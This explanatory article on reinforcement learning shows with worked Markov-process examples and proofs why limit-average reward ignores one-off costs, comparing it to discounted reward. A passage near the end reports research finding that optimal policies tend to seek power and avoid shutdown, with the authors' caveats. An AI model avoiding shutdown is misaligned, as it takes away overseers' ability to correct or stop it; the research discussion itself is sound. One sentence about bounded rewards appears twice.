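# Why limit-average reward ignores one-off choices, and what this means for specifying objectives in reinforcement learning

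## What do limit-average and discounted reward ask an agent to maximise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The designer supplies the reward, one number per step. If the task never ends, the plain sum of the rewards is usually infinite for good and bad behaviour alike. So the designer also has to choose an objective, a rule that turns an endless stream of rewards into one finite score. Most work uses discounted reward, a sum in which later steps carry smaller and smaller weights. The main alternative is limit-average reward, the average reward per step over the long run. A penalty that the agent incurs only finitely many times does not change the limit-average score, whatever its size.

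### Decision processes and policies

Both objectives apply to a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. At every step the agent observes its state, acts, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

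A University of Texas page quotes an old example of a taxi driver who works in three towns. The towns are the states, and the actions are cruising for passengers, queuing at a cab stand, and pulling over to wait for a radio call. The third action is unavailable in one town, which has no radio service.

A run is the whole unending sequence of states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so it might always cruise in town A. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, including the number of steps, so it might cruise on the first hundred visits to town A and queue after that. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) reports the known result that in an ordinary finite decision process, some stationary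 policy without randomness is optimal whether the objective is discounted or limit-average reward, so an agent can reach the best possible score without memory.

### The two formulas

Chance enters through the transitions and sometimes through the policy, so both objectives use expected rewards, the mean over all the runs that a policy might produce. Write r_t for the reward at step t. Under limit-average reward, a policy π that starts in state s scores

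$$g_\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right].$$

In words: add up the expected rewards of the first N steps, divide by N, and see what number the result approaches as N grows. That number is the policy's gain from s. Under discounted reward the same policy scores

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right],$$

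where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full now, at 90% one step later and at about 35% ten steps later. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite.

The repeating reward stream 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, ... has an average of 3 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1 after three. The average then rises above 1 and returns to it every three steps, by less each time, so the gain is 1. The discounted sum at γ = 0.9 is 3 × (1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + ...) = 3 / (1 − 0.729), or about 11.07. If the rewards come two steps later, giving 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, ..., the gain is still 1, but the discounted sum drops to about 8.97.

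Gain is a rate and the discounted sum is a total, so they have different units. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ makes them comparable. For the two streams, this gives 1.11 and 0.90 at γ = 0.9, and 1.01 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. Both rescaled scores approach the gain as γ tends to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) restates the standard result that this holds for any stationary policy.

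### When the average does not settle

The formula for gain applies only if the running average converges. It always does for a stationary policy in a finite process, but it may not for a history-dependent policy.

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, one giving reward 1 and the other 0. A stationary policy takes the rewarding action with some fixed probability p, so its average reward in the limit, or gain, is p. A policy that counts steps can instead take the rewarding action once, the other twice, the rewarding one four times, the other eight times, and keep doubling. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) analyses this reward sequence. The running average is 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros. At the end of successive blocks of ones it is 1, 5/7, 21/31, and so on, falling towards 2/3. Because each block is long enough to move the average from one of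 these levels to the other, the average keeps oscillating and has no limit.

Mathematicians instead use two substitutes that always exist when rewards are bounded. The lower limit is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, here 1/3, and the upper limit is the highest, here 2/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023) defines average payoff by the lower limit, which is the cautious choice because it counts only a level that the policy eventually sustains. The choice can matter a lot. *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (2020), which studies processes whose state the agent sees only in part, gives an example in which blocks of 0 and 1 grow so quickly that the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1. This requires a policy with unlimited memory, because the two limits coincide for any policy with finite memory.

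### Transient states and recurrent classes

In a simple example, an agent begins in a state called Start and can move to either Upper or Lower. Both lead only to Home, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The upper route gives a reward of 0 on both of its steps, while the lower route gives −100 on its first step and 0 on its second. The agent's only decision is at Start, and it determines whether the reward stream is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... or −100, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...

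Start, Upper and Lower are transient states, meaning the agent visits them only finitely often (here, at most once). Home forms a recurrent class, a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. If Home were two rooms and the agent walked back and forth between them for ever, the two rooms would form one recurrent class. In a finite process, every policy has at least one recurrent class, and every state is either transient or recurrent.

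Which of these labels a state gets depends on the policy. Suppose Home had a second action, a road back to Start. An agent that stays at Home still visits Start only once. An agent that always takes the road and the upper route circles through Start, Upper and Home for ever, so all three are recurrent.

In the original drawing, the decision at Start is a one-off choice, meaning the agent makes it only finitely many times in an unending run. Both routes have a gain of 1, because the effect of two early rewards on the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

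### Whether mistakes can be undone

The gain of a run depends on the recurrent class where it ends up, so an early choice can limit the gain an agent can reach by locking it out of the better classes. Types of decision process differ in whether this can happen.

With the road from Home back to Start, the process is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, given the right policy. Without the road, the process is only weakly communicating. It has one group of mutually reachable states that no action leads out of (here Home alone), plus some states that are transient whatever the agent does. The agent cannot return to Start, but every path arrives at Home. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, describe both types as ones where mistakes can always be undone, apart from what happens in the transient states. In both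 types, the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state. "Undone" refers to the agent's position and future rewards, so the agent does not get the 100 back. A one-off choice is recoverable if it leaves the agent's long-run behaviour and rewards unchanged, and the lower route is recoverable in this sense.

Suppose the diagram has a fifth circle, Pit, which the agent can enter from Lower and which loops to itself with reward 0. A policy that enters Pit from Lower has a gain of 0 from Start and 1 from Home. It has two recurrent classes, Pit and Home, which makes the process multichain, meaning that at least one policy has more than one recurrent class. Once in Pit, the agent cannot leave. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb again, or takes a risky route that wrecks its components. Boutilier and Puterman (1995), in *Process-Oriented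 Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*, mention unclimbable stairs and a broken egg.

A multichain process does not necessarily involve anything irreversible. Boutilier and Puterman's main example is an office robot that fetches mail, delivers coffee and tidies a laboratory. It can reach every situation from every other, so the process is communicating. The robot can also stay where it is. In a simpler process that consists only of rooms and has the same option, a policy of never moving makes each room its own recurrent class, so the process is both communicating and multichain. Permanent lock-out requires a multichain process that is not even weakly communicating, like the one with Pit.

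### An objective ranks all policies

An objective ranks all policies, though people usually think of it as a way to single out the best one. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define an objective as a ranking of the stationary policies in a given environment, with ties allowed. The environment includes the probability of starting in each state. They call this ranking a policy ordering, and compare 17 ways of stating objectives by which policy orderings each can express.

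Two objectives can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. Suppose the office robot has three possible policies: do every job, neglect the laboratory, or neglect the mail. One objective scores them 10, 9 and 2, and another scores them 10, 2 and 9. The designer could use either objective if training always found the best policy, but training often stops short because the number of possible situations is huge and computing power is limited. The robot then ends up with one of the flawed policies, and the objective's ordering determines which one. Subramani and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying orderings. They argue that when the best policy is out of reach, an objective that orders all the policies correctly is more likely to provide a useful training signal than one that only gets the best policy right.

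Ties matter for the same reason. If two policies have equal scores, the objective does not push training towards the one the designer prefers.

If an objective cannot produce a particular ordering of the stationary policies, it cannot produce any ordering of a larger set of policies that contains that ordering. Negative results of this kind therefore also apply to agents with memory.

### Where the average criterion comes from, and its appeal

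The average criterion goes back to Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), which is also the source of the taxi driver example. Howard (2002) recalled that the book grew out of work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which wanted a policy for mailing its catalogues. The model had about 50 states and changed state once a season, and the reward was the profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Howard and his colleagues computed the best policy under both discounted and average reward, and predicted a gain in profitability of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. The work led Howard to suspect there was a more direct way to find the best policy, and he found one. The book doesn't mention Sears because the work was confidential.

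Two years later, in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) found the undiscounted problem "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one, and approached it by letting the discount factor rise towards 1. He proved that every finite process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such policies are now called Blackwell-optimal.

The case for averaging is strongest in tasks with no end point. Boutilier and Puterman observe that a robot never finishes a goal like "keep the lab tidy". A discount factor γ of 0.9 would make a tidy lab one step from now worth 90% as much as one today. That makes sense for money, which earns interest, but it is hard to defend for an office robot, and it biases the robot towards quick rewards. Raising the factor towards 1 weakens the bias but can make the computation very slow. Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounting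 also has a real meaning when a task may break off at any step with a fixed probability of 1 − γ. Without interest or such a risk, the factor is an artefact of the method that somebody has to tune.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) also recommends the average for cyclic tasks, where an optimal policy keeps returning to the same states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a natural fit for long-running control systems, though many questions remain open about how much data an agent needs to learn under it.

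## Why does a choice made only finitely often leave the average unchanged?

Averaging over N steps divides every reward by N. The contribution of a penalty on a single step therefore approaches zero as N grows, while rewards that keep arriving still affect the average because their total grows with N.

### The proof

Take two runs whose rewards all lie between −R and R, and suppose that the rewards differ on at most k steps. On each of those steps the gap is at most 2R, which happens when one run receives R and the other −R. On every other step the gap is zero. So the totals after N steps differ by at most 2kR, however large N is. Writing A_N and B_N for the two averages,

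$$|A_N-B_N|\le\frac{2kR}{N}.$$

Since k and R stay fixed while N grows, the right-hand side goes to 0. If one average converges, the other therefore converges to the same number. If one keeps oscillating, as it does when the rewards come in blocks of ones and zeros that double in length, the other also oscillates, with the same lower and upper limits.

The bound counts steps on which the *rewards* differ, and a single choice can make the rewards differ forever. Suppose Home is two rooms that give rewards of 2 and 0, and the agent alternates between them. If the lower route took three steps instead of two, the agent would arrive out of phase, and the two runs would get different rewards on every later step. No finite k would then exist, but both runs would still average 1.

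The count is slightly different when two runs have finite openings of a and b steps, with a ≤ b, followed by the same endless tail of rewards. After N ≥ b steps, both runs have collected the first N − b rewards of the tail, and these cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The remaining rewards are the a + b from the openings and the b − a extra tail rewards in the run with the shorter opening, which makes 2b in all. Each is at most R in size, so the averages differ by at most 2bR/N, which also goes to 0 as N grows.

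Game theorists call the limit average "mean payoff" and this property "prefix-independence". *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games (journal version)* (2022) defines a payoff as prefix-independent if adding any finite history to the start of a play leaves the payoff unchanged, and notes that mean payoff meets this definition. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) points out that total payoff does not. If Home gave a reward of 0 per step, the two routes would have totals of 0 and −100. With a reward of 1 per step at Home, both totals are infinite, so the sum doesn't distinguish the routes either. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) lists prefix-independence among the useful features of mean-payoff games. It helps anyone solving a game, because the value of a position does not depend on how the players got there, but it is a defect for a designer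 who cares how the agent got there.

The result is much the same when chance is involved. Suppose Lower is icy, so that at each step there the agent slips with probability 1/2, stays where it is and loses another 100. There is no upper limit on how many times it might slip, but on average it slips once. Compared with the upper route, the expected loss is 100 on the way in, 100 for slipping and 1 for the step at Home that the slip delays. The total is 201, so the expected loss per step over N steps is 201/N, which goes to 0 as N grows.

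### The two routes in numbers

On the original ice-free diagram, the upper route earns N − 2 in the first N steps and the lower route earns N − 102.

| Steps | Average, upper route | Average, lower route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | −9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 0.999898 | 0.0001 |

The gap is exactly 100/N. With k = 1 and R = 100, the general bound is 200/N. It is twice as large because it covers the case where a step's reward is +100 on one route and −100 on the other.

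If the penalty is −C instead of −100, the gap after N steps is C/N. With C at one billion, the gap takes ten billion steps to shrink to 0.1, but the gain of the lower route is still 1. A larger penalty makes the average take longer to recover but doesn't change its limit.

It matters that the designer fixes the reward function before N grows. If the penalty for the lower route were N in a run of N steps, the gap would stay at 1. But that would require a new reward function for each horizon, and limit-average reward uses a single one for the whole unending run.

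### No reward function separates the routes

The example uses one particular set of rewards, but putting the penalty somewhere else would not help. Subramani and colleagues (ICLR 2024) prove this in Proposition 3.7, which states that discounted reward and linear temporal logic can both express some policy ordering that limit-average reward cannot.

The proof uses the same diagram as the running example, with Start, Upper, Lower and Home labelled s_0, s_A, s_B and s_C. The ordering to express is simply that the upper route is strictly better than the lower. Let the designer pick any rewards at all: u_1 and u_2 for the two steps of the upper route, l_1 and l_2 for the lower, and h for each step at s_C. The two gains are

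$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{u_1+u_2+(N-2)h}{N}=h,\qquad \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{l_1+l_2+(N-2)h}{N}=h.$$

The two policies tie whatever the five numbers are. Policies that choose at random tie with them too, because every policy in this environment ends up at s_C, where no choices remain. Limit-average reward can therefore express only one ordering here, in which all policies are equally good.

Discounted reward can express the task. Subramani and colleagues give a reward of 1 for the move from s_0 to s_A and 0 for every other move, so the upper policy scores 1 and the lower scores 0. Any discount factor works because the reward comes on the first step, which has a weight of γ⁰ = 1.

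Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about whole runs, with operators such as "next", "always", "until" and "eventually". When a formula is used as an objective, a run scores 1 if the formula is true of it and 0 otherwise, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. The formula "eventually s_A" gives the upper policy 1 and the lower policy 0. It distinguishes the two policies because it is not prefix-independent. If the first two steps of the upper run are removed, the remaining run never visits s_A and the formula is false.

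However, a formula of this kind cannot express degrees of success. In another proof, Subramani and colleagues take a single state with three actions and ask for a strict ranking of the three policies that always repeat one action. Discounted and limit-average reward can both express this ranking. Linear temporal logic cannot, because each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't, which gives only two values for three policies. Similarly, a formula can specify that the agent took the upper route, but no single formula can rank three fixed routes as good, bad and worse.

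### What the theorem assumes

In this framework, one formalism can express another only if it can reproduce all of the other's orderings in every finite environment. A single ordering that it cannot reproduce in a single environment is enough for a negative result, which is why a four-state example suffices. Proposition 3.5 in the same paper gives an ordering that limit-average reward can express and discounted reward cannot, so limit-average reward is not the weaker formalism overall. Subramani and colleagues write that they found no earlier work on what limit averages can express.

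The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, stationary policies (possibly random ones), and rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The first two assumptions were chosen to stay close to common algorithms. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, is guaranteed to converge only in the finite case and produces only stationary policies. Finiteness also guarantees that the constant R in the proof above exists, since a finite list of transitions has a largest and a smallest reward.

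The restriction to stationary policies limits one-off choices to transient states, because a stationary policy treats every visit to a state alike and so cannot do something only once in a state that it keeps revisiting. Suppose Home has a second action, breaking a vase, which gives a reward of −99 instead of 1 and leaves the agent at Home. A stationary policy that breaks a vase with probability q on each visit has a gain of 1 − 100q, or 0.9 at q = 0.001, so the broken vases lower the average. Only an agent with memory can break exactly one vase, for example on its thousandth step. The proof applies to that agent, and its gain is 1.

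Like all of Subramani and colleagues' negative results, Proposition 3.7 holds for agents with memory. Memory makes no difference here because the agent decides only once, at the first step, when it has nothing to remember. Some of Subramani and colleagues' positive results fail when policies have memory, and they leave parts of that comparison open.

### Policies that coincide after a finite time

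The four-state example illustrates a more general statement. Subramani and colleagues use the term "trajectory lottery" for the probability distribution over runs that a policy produces in an environment. They write that limit-average reward cannot distinguish policies that produce the same lottery after a finite amount of time, even if the lotteries differ over the opening steps.

This follows from applying the same arithmetic to expected rewards. If the lotteries coincide from step T onwards, both policies have the same expected reward at each of those steps. Only the first T steps can make the expected totals differ, so the averages differ by at most 2TR/N.

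Requiring two policies to have the same distribution over later steps is weaker than requiring their runs to coincide. Suppose each route leads with probability 1/2 to an east wing that gives a reward of 2 per step forever, and with probability 1/2 to a west wing that gives 0. If one agent takes the upper route and ends up in the east wing, while another takes the lower route and ends up in the west wing, their runs never agree again. The two policies still have the same distribution over everything from the third step on, and both have a gain of 1.

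The condition is sufficient for a tie but not necessary. The three-step detour into the two alternating rooms still produces a tie, even though the lotteries differ at every step.

### Transient states have weight zero

The same result has a compact form in matrices. For a stationary policy, let P be the transition matrix, with one row and one column per state, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The power Pᵗ then gives the probabilities for t steps ahead. Let r be the list of expected one-step rewards, one per state. As Yu and Heidt restate the standard formula, the gain is

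$$g=P^{*}r,\qquad P^{*}=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}P^{t}.$$

The entry of the limiting matrix P* in row s and column s′ is the expected long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends in s′ after starting in s. P* is defined as a limit of averages because Pᵗ itself does not converge in cyclic cases. If the agent alternates between two rooms, for example, Pᵗ keeps switching between two matrices, but its average converges to one half for each room. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that P* exists for every finite transition matrix, including periodic and multichain ones.

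For the running example, put the states in the order Start, Upper, Lower, Home, and let the agent take the upper route with probability p. Then

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&p&1-p&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P^{*}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}-100(1-p)\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty is in the first entry of r, and P* multiplies that entry by 0 in every row. The agent controls only the probability p, which does not appear in P*. The gain is 1 from every state, whatever the value of p.

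The zeros follow from a general theorem about Markov chains, which Allamigeon, Gaubert and Skomra (2016) take from a textbook and state in *Solving generic nonarchimedean semidefinite programs using stochastic game algorithms*. If s′ is transient, its whole column in P* is zero, because in a finite process the expected number of visits to s′ is finite, so that number divided by N goes to 0 as N grows. If s′ is recurrent, the entry in row s is the probability of ever reaching s′ from s, divided by the expected number of steps between visits to s′. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) describes average reward in the same terms, as the one-step reward weighted by the proportion of time spent in each state, with transient states given zero weight.

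Allamigeon and colleagues also derive a formula that shows when the same −100 would affect the average. Starting from a recurrent state, the gain is the expected reward collected before the agent returns, divided by the expected time until it returns. Suppose the road from Home to Start is restored, taking it gives a reward of 1 like any other step at Home, and the agent always takes it. Each lap then has three steps. A lap by the upper route earns 1, for a gain of 1/3, while a lap by the lower route earns −99, for a gain of −33. The penalty lowers the gain because an agent on the lower route incurs it on every lap, or one step in three.

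Ignoring the start-up period can cause practical problems for engineers. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of RotorNet, a computer network whose optical links follow a fixed repeating schedule. In one test, a defect that took up 2% of a usable time slot cut throughput by 11% compared with ideal service. This loss recurs in every cycle, so it lowers the long-run average, and fixing it means changing the schedule or the hardware. A backlog that builds up only once, at start-up, needs a different remedy and doesn't change the long-run average. Xu and Aggarwal therefore propose reporting the losses incurred before the system reaches its long-run regime separately from the regime itself.

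### Deviations that never stop

The proof needs finitely many differences only because it fixes k. Suppose instead that the number of deviations grows, and the agent makes D(N) of them in the first N steps. If each one reduces the total reward by 100 and leaves the agent where it was, the loss per step is 100 × D(N)/N. This goes to 0 whenever D(N) grows more slowly than N, even if D(N) has no upper limit.

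Suppose the agent at Home breaks a vase at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It breaks 20 vases in the first million steps, the last at step 524,288. The total loss is 2,000, or 0.002 per step. Each doubling of the running time adds one more broken vase and 100 to the total loss, which therefore grows without bound, but the gain remains exactly 1. Other schedules give the following losses.

| Steps on which the agent breaks a vase | Vases in the first million steps | Loss per step by then | Loss per step after a trillion steps | Gain |
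|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 20 | 0.002 | 0.000000004 | 1 |
| Square numbers | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Prime numbers | 78,498 | 7.85 | 3.76 | 1 |
| Every thousandth step | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After a million steps, an agent that breaks a vase on every square-numbered step and one that breaks a vase on every thousandth step have each broken 1,000 vases. Limit-average reward ranks the first agent equal to one that never breaks anything, and the second strictly lower.

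The primes are the more disturbing case because they thin out so slowly. After a trillion steps the agent's running average is still about −2.76, whereas leaving the vases alone would have earned it 1 per step. The average loss per step does not fall to 0.1 until well past 10⁴³⁴ steps. The gain is still 1, so an agent can score perfectly under limit-average reward and do poorly over any period that anyone could observe.

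One condition on this extension is that the loss from each deviation must not grow too fast. If the vase at step 1 reduced the reward by 1, the one at step 2 by 2, the one at step 4 by 4, and so on, the total loss after N steps would lie between N and 2N, so the average would stay at least 1 lower. This cannot happen in a finite process, because its rewards have a fixed lower limit.

 A finite process rules this out, because its rewards have a fixed lower limit.

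The agent also needs unlimited memory, because it must keep track of ever-longer waits. If its memory is finite, the memory and the environment's state together form a larger but still finite chain, so the theorem about P* still applies. Each deviation then occurs either in a transient state, and so only finitely often, or in a recurrent state, where it takes up a fixed positive share of all steps and lowers the gain.

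## Which one-off choices does the average still count?

A single act can raise or lower the limit average if it determines where the agent spends the rest of the run. An act that reduces reward for only finitely many steps leaves the limit average unchanged.

### The gain as a weighted average

Under a stationary policy in a finite process, every run eventually enters one of the policy's recurrent classes and stays there. The gain is therefore an average over those classes:

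$$g_\pi(s)=\sum_{C} q_\pi(s,C)\,\bar r_\pi(C).$$

Here q_π(s, C) is the probability that a run from s ends in class C, and r̄_π(C) is the average reward per step inside C.

The formula follows from g = P*r, where transient states have weight zero. The weight of a state s′ in C is the probability of reaching s′ from s times the share of steps an agent in C spends in s′. An agent that enters C visits all of its states, so the probability of reaching s′ is the probability of ending in C. Adding up the weighted rewards class by class gives the formula.

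The rewards that the agent collects before it enters a class do not affect the gain. A one-off choice can change the gain only by changing the probability of entering each class or the average reward within it, and even then the changes may cancel out. For example, shifting probability between two classes that both average 1 has no effect.

Under a stationary policy, a choice in a transient state can change only the probability of ending up in each recurrent class, because it doesn't affect what the agent does once inside a class. Lasting damage is represented as a different class. If a robot dents a wheel on the lower route and then earns 0.9 per step at Home instead of 1, the state has to include the dent, so "Home with a dented wheel" and "Home" are separate states.

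An agent with memory can also let an early choice determine its later behaviour. For example, it might break a vase on every thousandth step at Home if it took the lower route at Start, and never otherwise. Taking the lower route then reduces the average reward at Home from 1 to 0.9.

### A small risk against a huge loss

Suppose the upper route still pays 0 on both steps, but now has a 1% chance of ending in Pit, the permanent state worth 0 per step. The lower route always leads to Home, but its first step costs a billion instead of 100. The gains from Start are

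$$g_{\text{upper}}=0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99,\qquad g_{\text{lower}}=1.$$

Limit-average reward ranks the lower route strictly higher because the upper route's 1% risk reduces the gain by 0.01, while the lower route's one-time loss of a billion has no effect on it. Over N steps, the upper route earns an expected 0.99(N − 2) and the lower route earns N − 2 − 1,000,000,000, so the lower route takes about a hundred billion steps to catch up.

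The gamble's average reward is 1 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other. The gain is the mean of these, 0.99, so under limit-average reward the gamble is equivalent to a guaranteed permanent state with a reward of 0.99 per step.

A smaller risk lowers the gain by less, but avoiding it still takes priority over avoiding any recoverable loss. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of Pit, the upper route would have a gain of 1 − 10⁻¹², which is still below 1.

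This priority is visible in the optimality equations for multichain processes, which Yu and Heidt give as a nested pair. Write g*(s) for the best gain that any policy can achieve from state s, and p(s′ | s, a) for the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The first equation is

$$g^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g^*(s').$$

The first equation contains no one-step rewards. An action satisfies it if the action keeps the best achievable gain, on average, as high as possible. The second equation does contain one-step rewards, but it applies only to actions that satisfy the first. In the example, moving to Upper reduces the best achievable gain to 0.99, while moving to Lower keeps it at 1. The first equation therefore rules out moving to Upper, so the billion has no effect on the choice.

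### When an irreversible act counts

Whether a fall into Pit is irreversible can depend on the policy as well as on the environment. Suppose Pit has a ladder back to Home, and climbing it gives a reward of −1,000,000. An agent that always climbs out recovers from the fall and has a gain of 1, but the fall is permanent for an agent that never uses the ladder.

Some irreversible acts also leave the gain unchanged. Suppose the agent smashes a unique vase on its way to Home, where it receives a reward of 1 per step with or without the vase. No policy can restore the vase, but the average reward is 1 either way.

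| What happens after the choice at Start | Gain |
|---|---|
| The agent loses a billion, then reaches Home | 1 |
| 1% chance of Pit, with no way out | 0.99 |
| 1% chance of Pit, and the agent always climbs out for a million | 1 |
| 1% chance of Pit, and the agent never uses the ladder | 0.99 |
| The agent destroys a unique vase, and Home still pays 1 | 1 |

Limit-average reward discourages irreversible acts only when they reduce the reward on a lasting share of later steps, so a designer cannot rely on it to discourage all such acts.

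### Any finite cost for any permanent improvement

Suppose the agent can give up C in reward once to earn an extra δ on every later step. After N steps it is ahead by about δN − C, which becomes positive after C/δ steps. Its limit-average reward rises by δ, whatever the value of C.

Suppose an agent can give up 1,000,000 units of reward once to gain an extra 0.001 per step from then on. It needs a billion steps to recover the loss, which is about 32 years at one step per second or 2.7 million years at one step per day. Limit-average reward still favors the trade, while a discounting agent makes it only if its discount factor is close enough to 1.

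If the machine will last ten million steps, the purchase costs 1,000,000 and returns 10,000. The purchase is justified only by the model's assumption that the run never ends.

The trade also makes the best policy sensitive to small errors in the reward function. Suppose two permanent states are equally good, but the designer estimates their rewards at 1.000 and 1.001 per step. An agent that maximises limit-average reward will accept any finite loss of reward to reach the second. If the objective counted that loss, the error would change the agent's choice only if the agent stayed long enough for the extra 0.001 per step to add up to more than the loss.

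Since a finite loss of reward does not change the long-run average, the best policy depends only on which long-run patterns of states the agent can reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study which patterns are best across many reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can choose either permanent shutdown or a hallway with two rooms, and can settle in either room. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown and the two rooms, and in four of them one of the rooms is best. Their Theorem 6.13 generalises this count to any finite process with rewards attached to states. It compares two sets of long-run patterns, assuming that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and that neither set shares a state with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, among all the ways to assign a given list of rewards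 to the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In many environments, average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown, although the theorem does not determine which route they take to their destination. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, not arbitrary ones. Turner and Tadepalli add in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal. Turner also argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that deep reinforcement learning does not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal.

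### Delay is free

We can add a third action, waiting, to Start in the original diagram. It gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent at Start. An agent that waits T steps and then takes the upper route receives a total reward of N − T − 2 in the first N steps. Its average is 1 − (T + 2)/N, which tends to 1 as N grows, for every finite T. An agent that waits a trillion steps before taking the upper route therefore has the same gain as one that takes it immediately, but an agent that waits forever has a gain of 0.

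This makes procrastination hard to rule out one step at a time. Setting out now always gives the same average reward as setting out one step later, so an agent that breaks every tie by waiting never leaves.

Yu and Heidt's first equation does not prevent this. The best achievable gain from Start is 1, and it is still 1 after a step of waiting, so waiting passes the test every time. The second equation is needed to exclude it:

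$$g^*(s)+h(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

The maximum is over the actions that passed the first test, r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and h(s) reflects how good state s is as a starting point. Waiting at Start could attain the maximum only if 1 + h(Start) = 0 + h(Start), which is impossible. A policy that satisfies both equations therefore never waits, although a policy that waits for a trillion steps and then leaves has the same gain.

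Delay lowers the gain if the opportunity might disappear. Suppose that on each step of waiting there is a 1% chance that both routes close for good, leaving the agent at Start with a reward of 0 per step. Waiting T steps then gives a gain of 0.99ᵀ, which is about 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. Each step of waiting counts because it lowers the probability of ending at Home.

Postponing a permanent harm likewise does not raise the agent's gain. If the agent spends a trillion steps at Home, collecting a total reward of a trillion, and then enters Pit for good, its gain is 0, the same as if it had gone to Pit at once.

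### Where the score jumps

A stationary policy cannot wait for exactly T steps, but it can leave with probability α on each step, which makes the average wait 1/α steps. As α approaches 0, the expected wait grows without limit while the gain stays the same. At α = 0, the agent never leaves, and the gain jumps to a different value.

Subramani and colleagues use this jump to prove Proposition 3.5, which gives a policy ordering that limit-average reward can express and discounted reward cannot. Their environment has two states. In s_0, the agent can stay or move to s_A, which it can never leave. The reward is 1 for each step that starts in s_0 and 0 for each step in s_A. Leaving s_0 is a one-off choice because the agent can do it at most once in a run.

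If the agent leaves with probability α on each step, the chance that it is still in s_0 at step t is (1 − α)ᵗ. For α > 0, its expected average over N steps is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^t=\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^N}{\alpha N}\le\frac{1}{\alpha N}.$$

The right-hand side goes to 0 as N grows, so the gain is 0 for every α above 0. If α = 0, the agent earns 1 on every step and the gain is 1. The policy of never leaving therefore ranks strictly first, and all the others tie for second.

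| Chance of leaving per step | Average over 1,000 steps | Average over a million steps | Discounted score × (1 − γ), γ = 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9995 | 0.632 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.910 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0 |

The average over any fixed number of steps changes smoothly with α. The jump appears only as the number of steps goes to infinity, because the state s_0 is a recurrent class at α = 0 but transient at any larger α, so its weight in the gain formula drops from 1 to 0.

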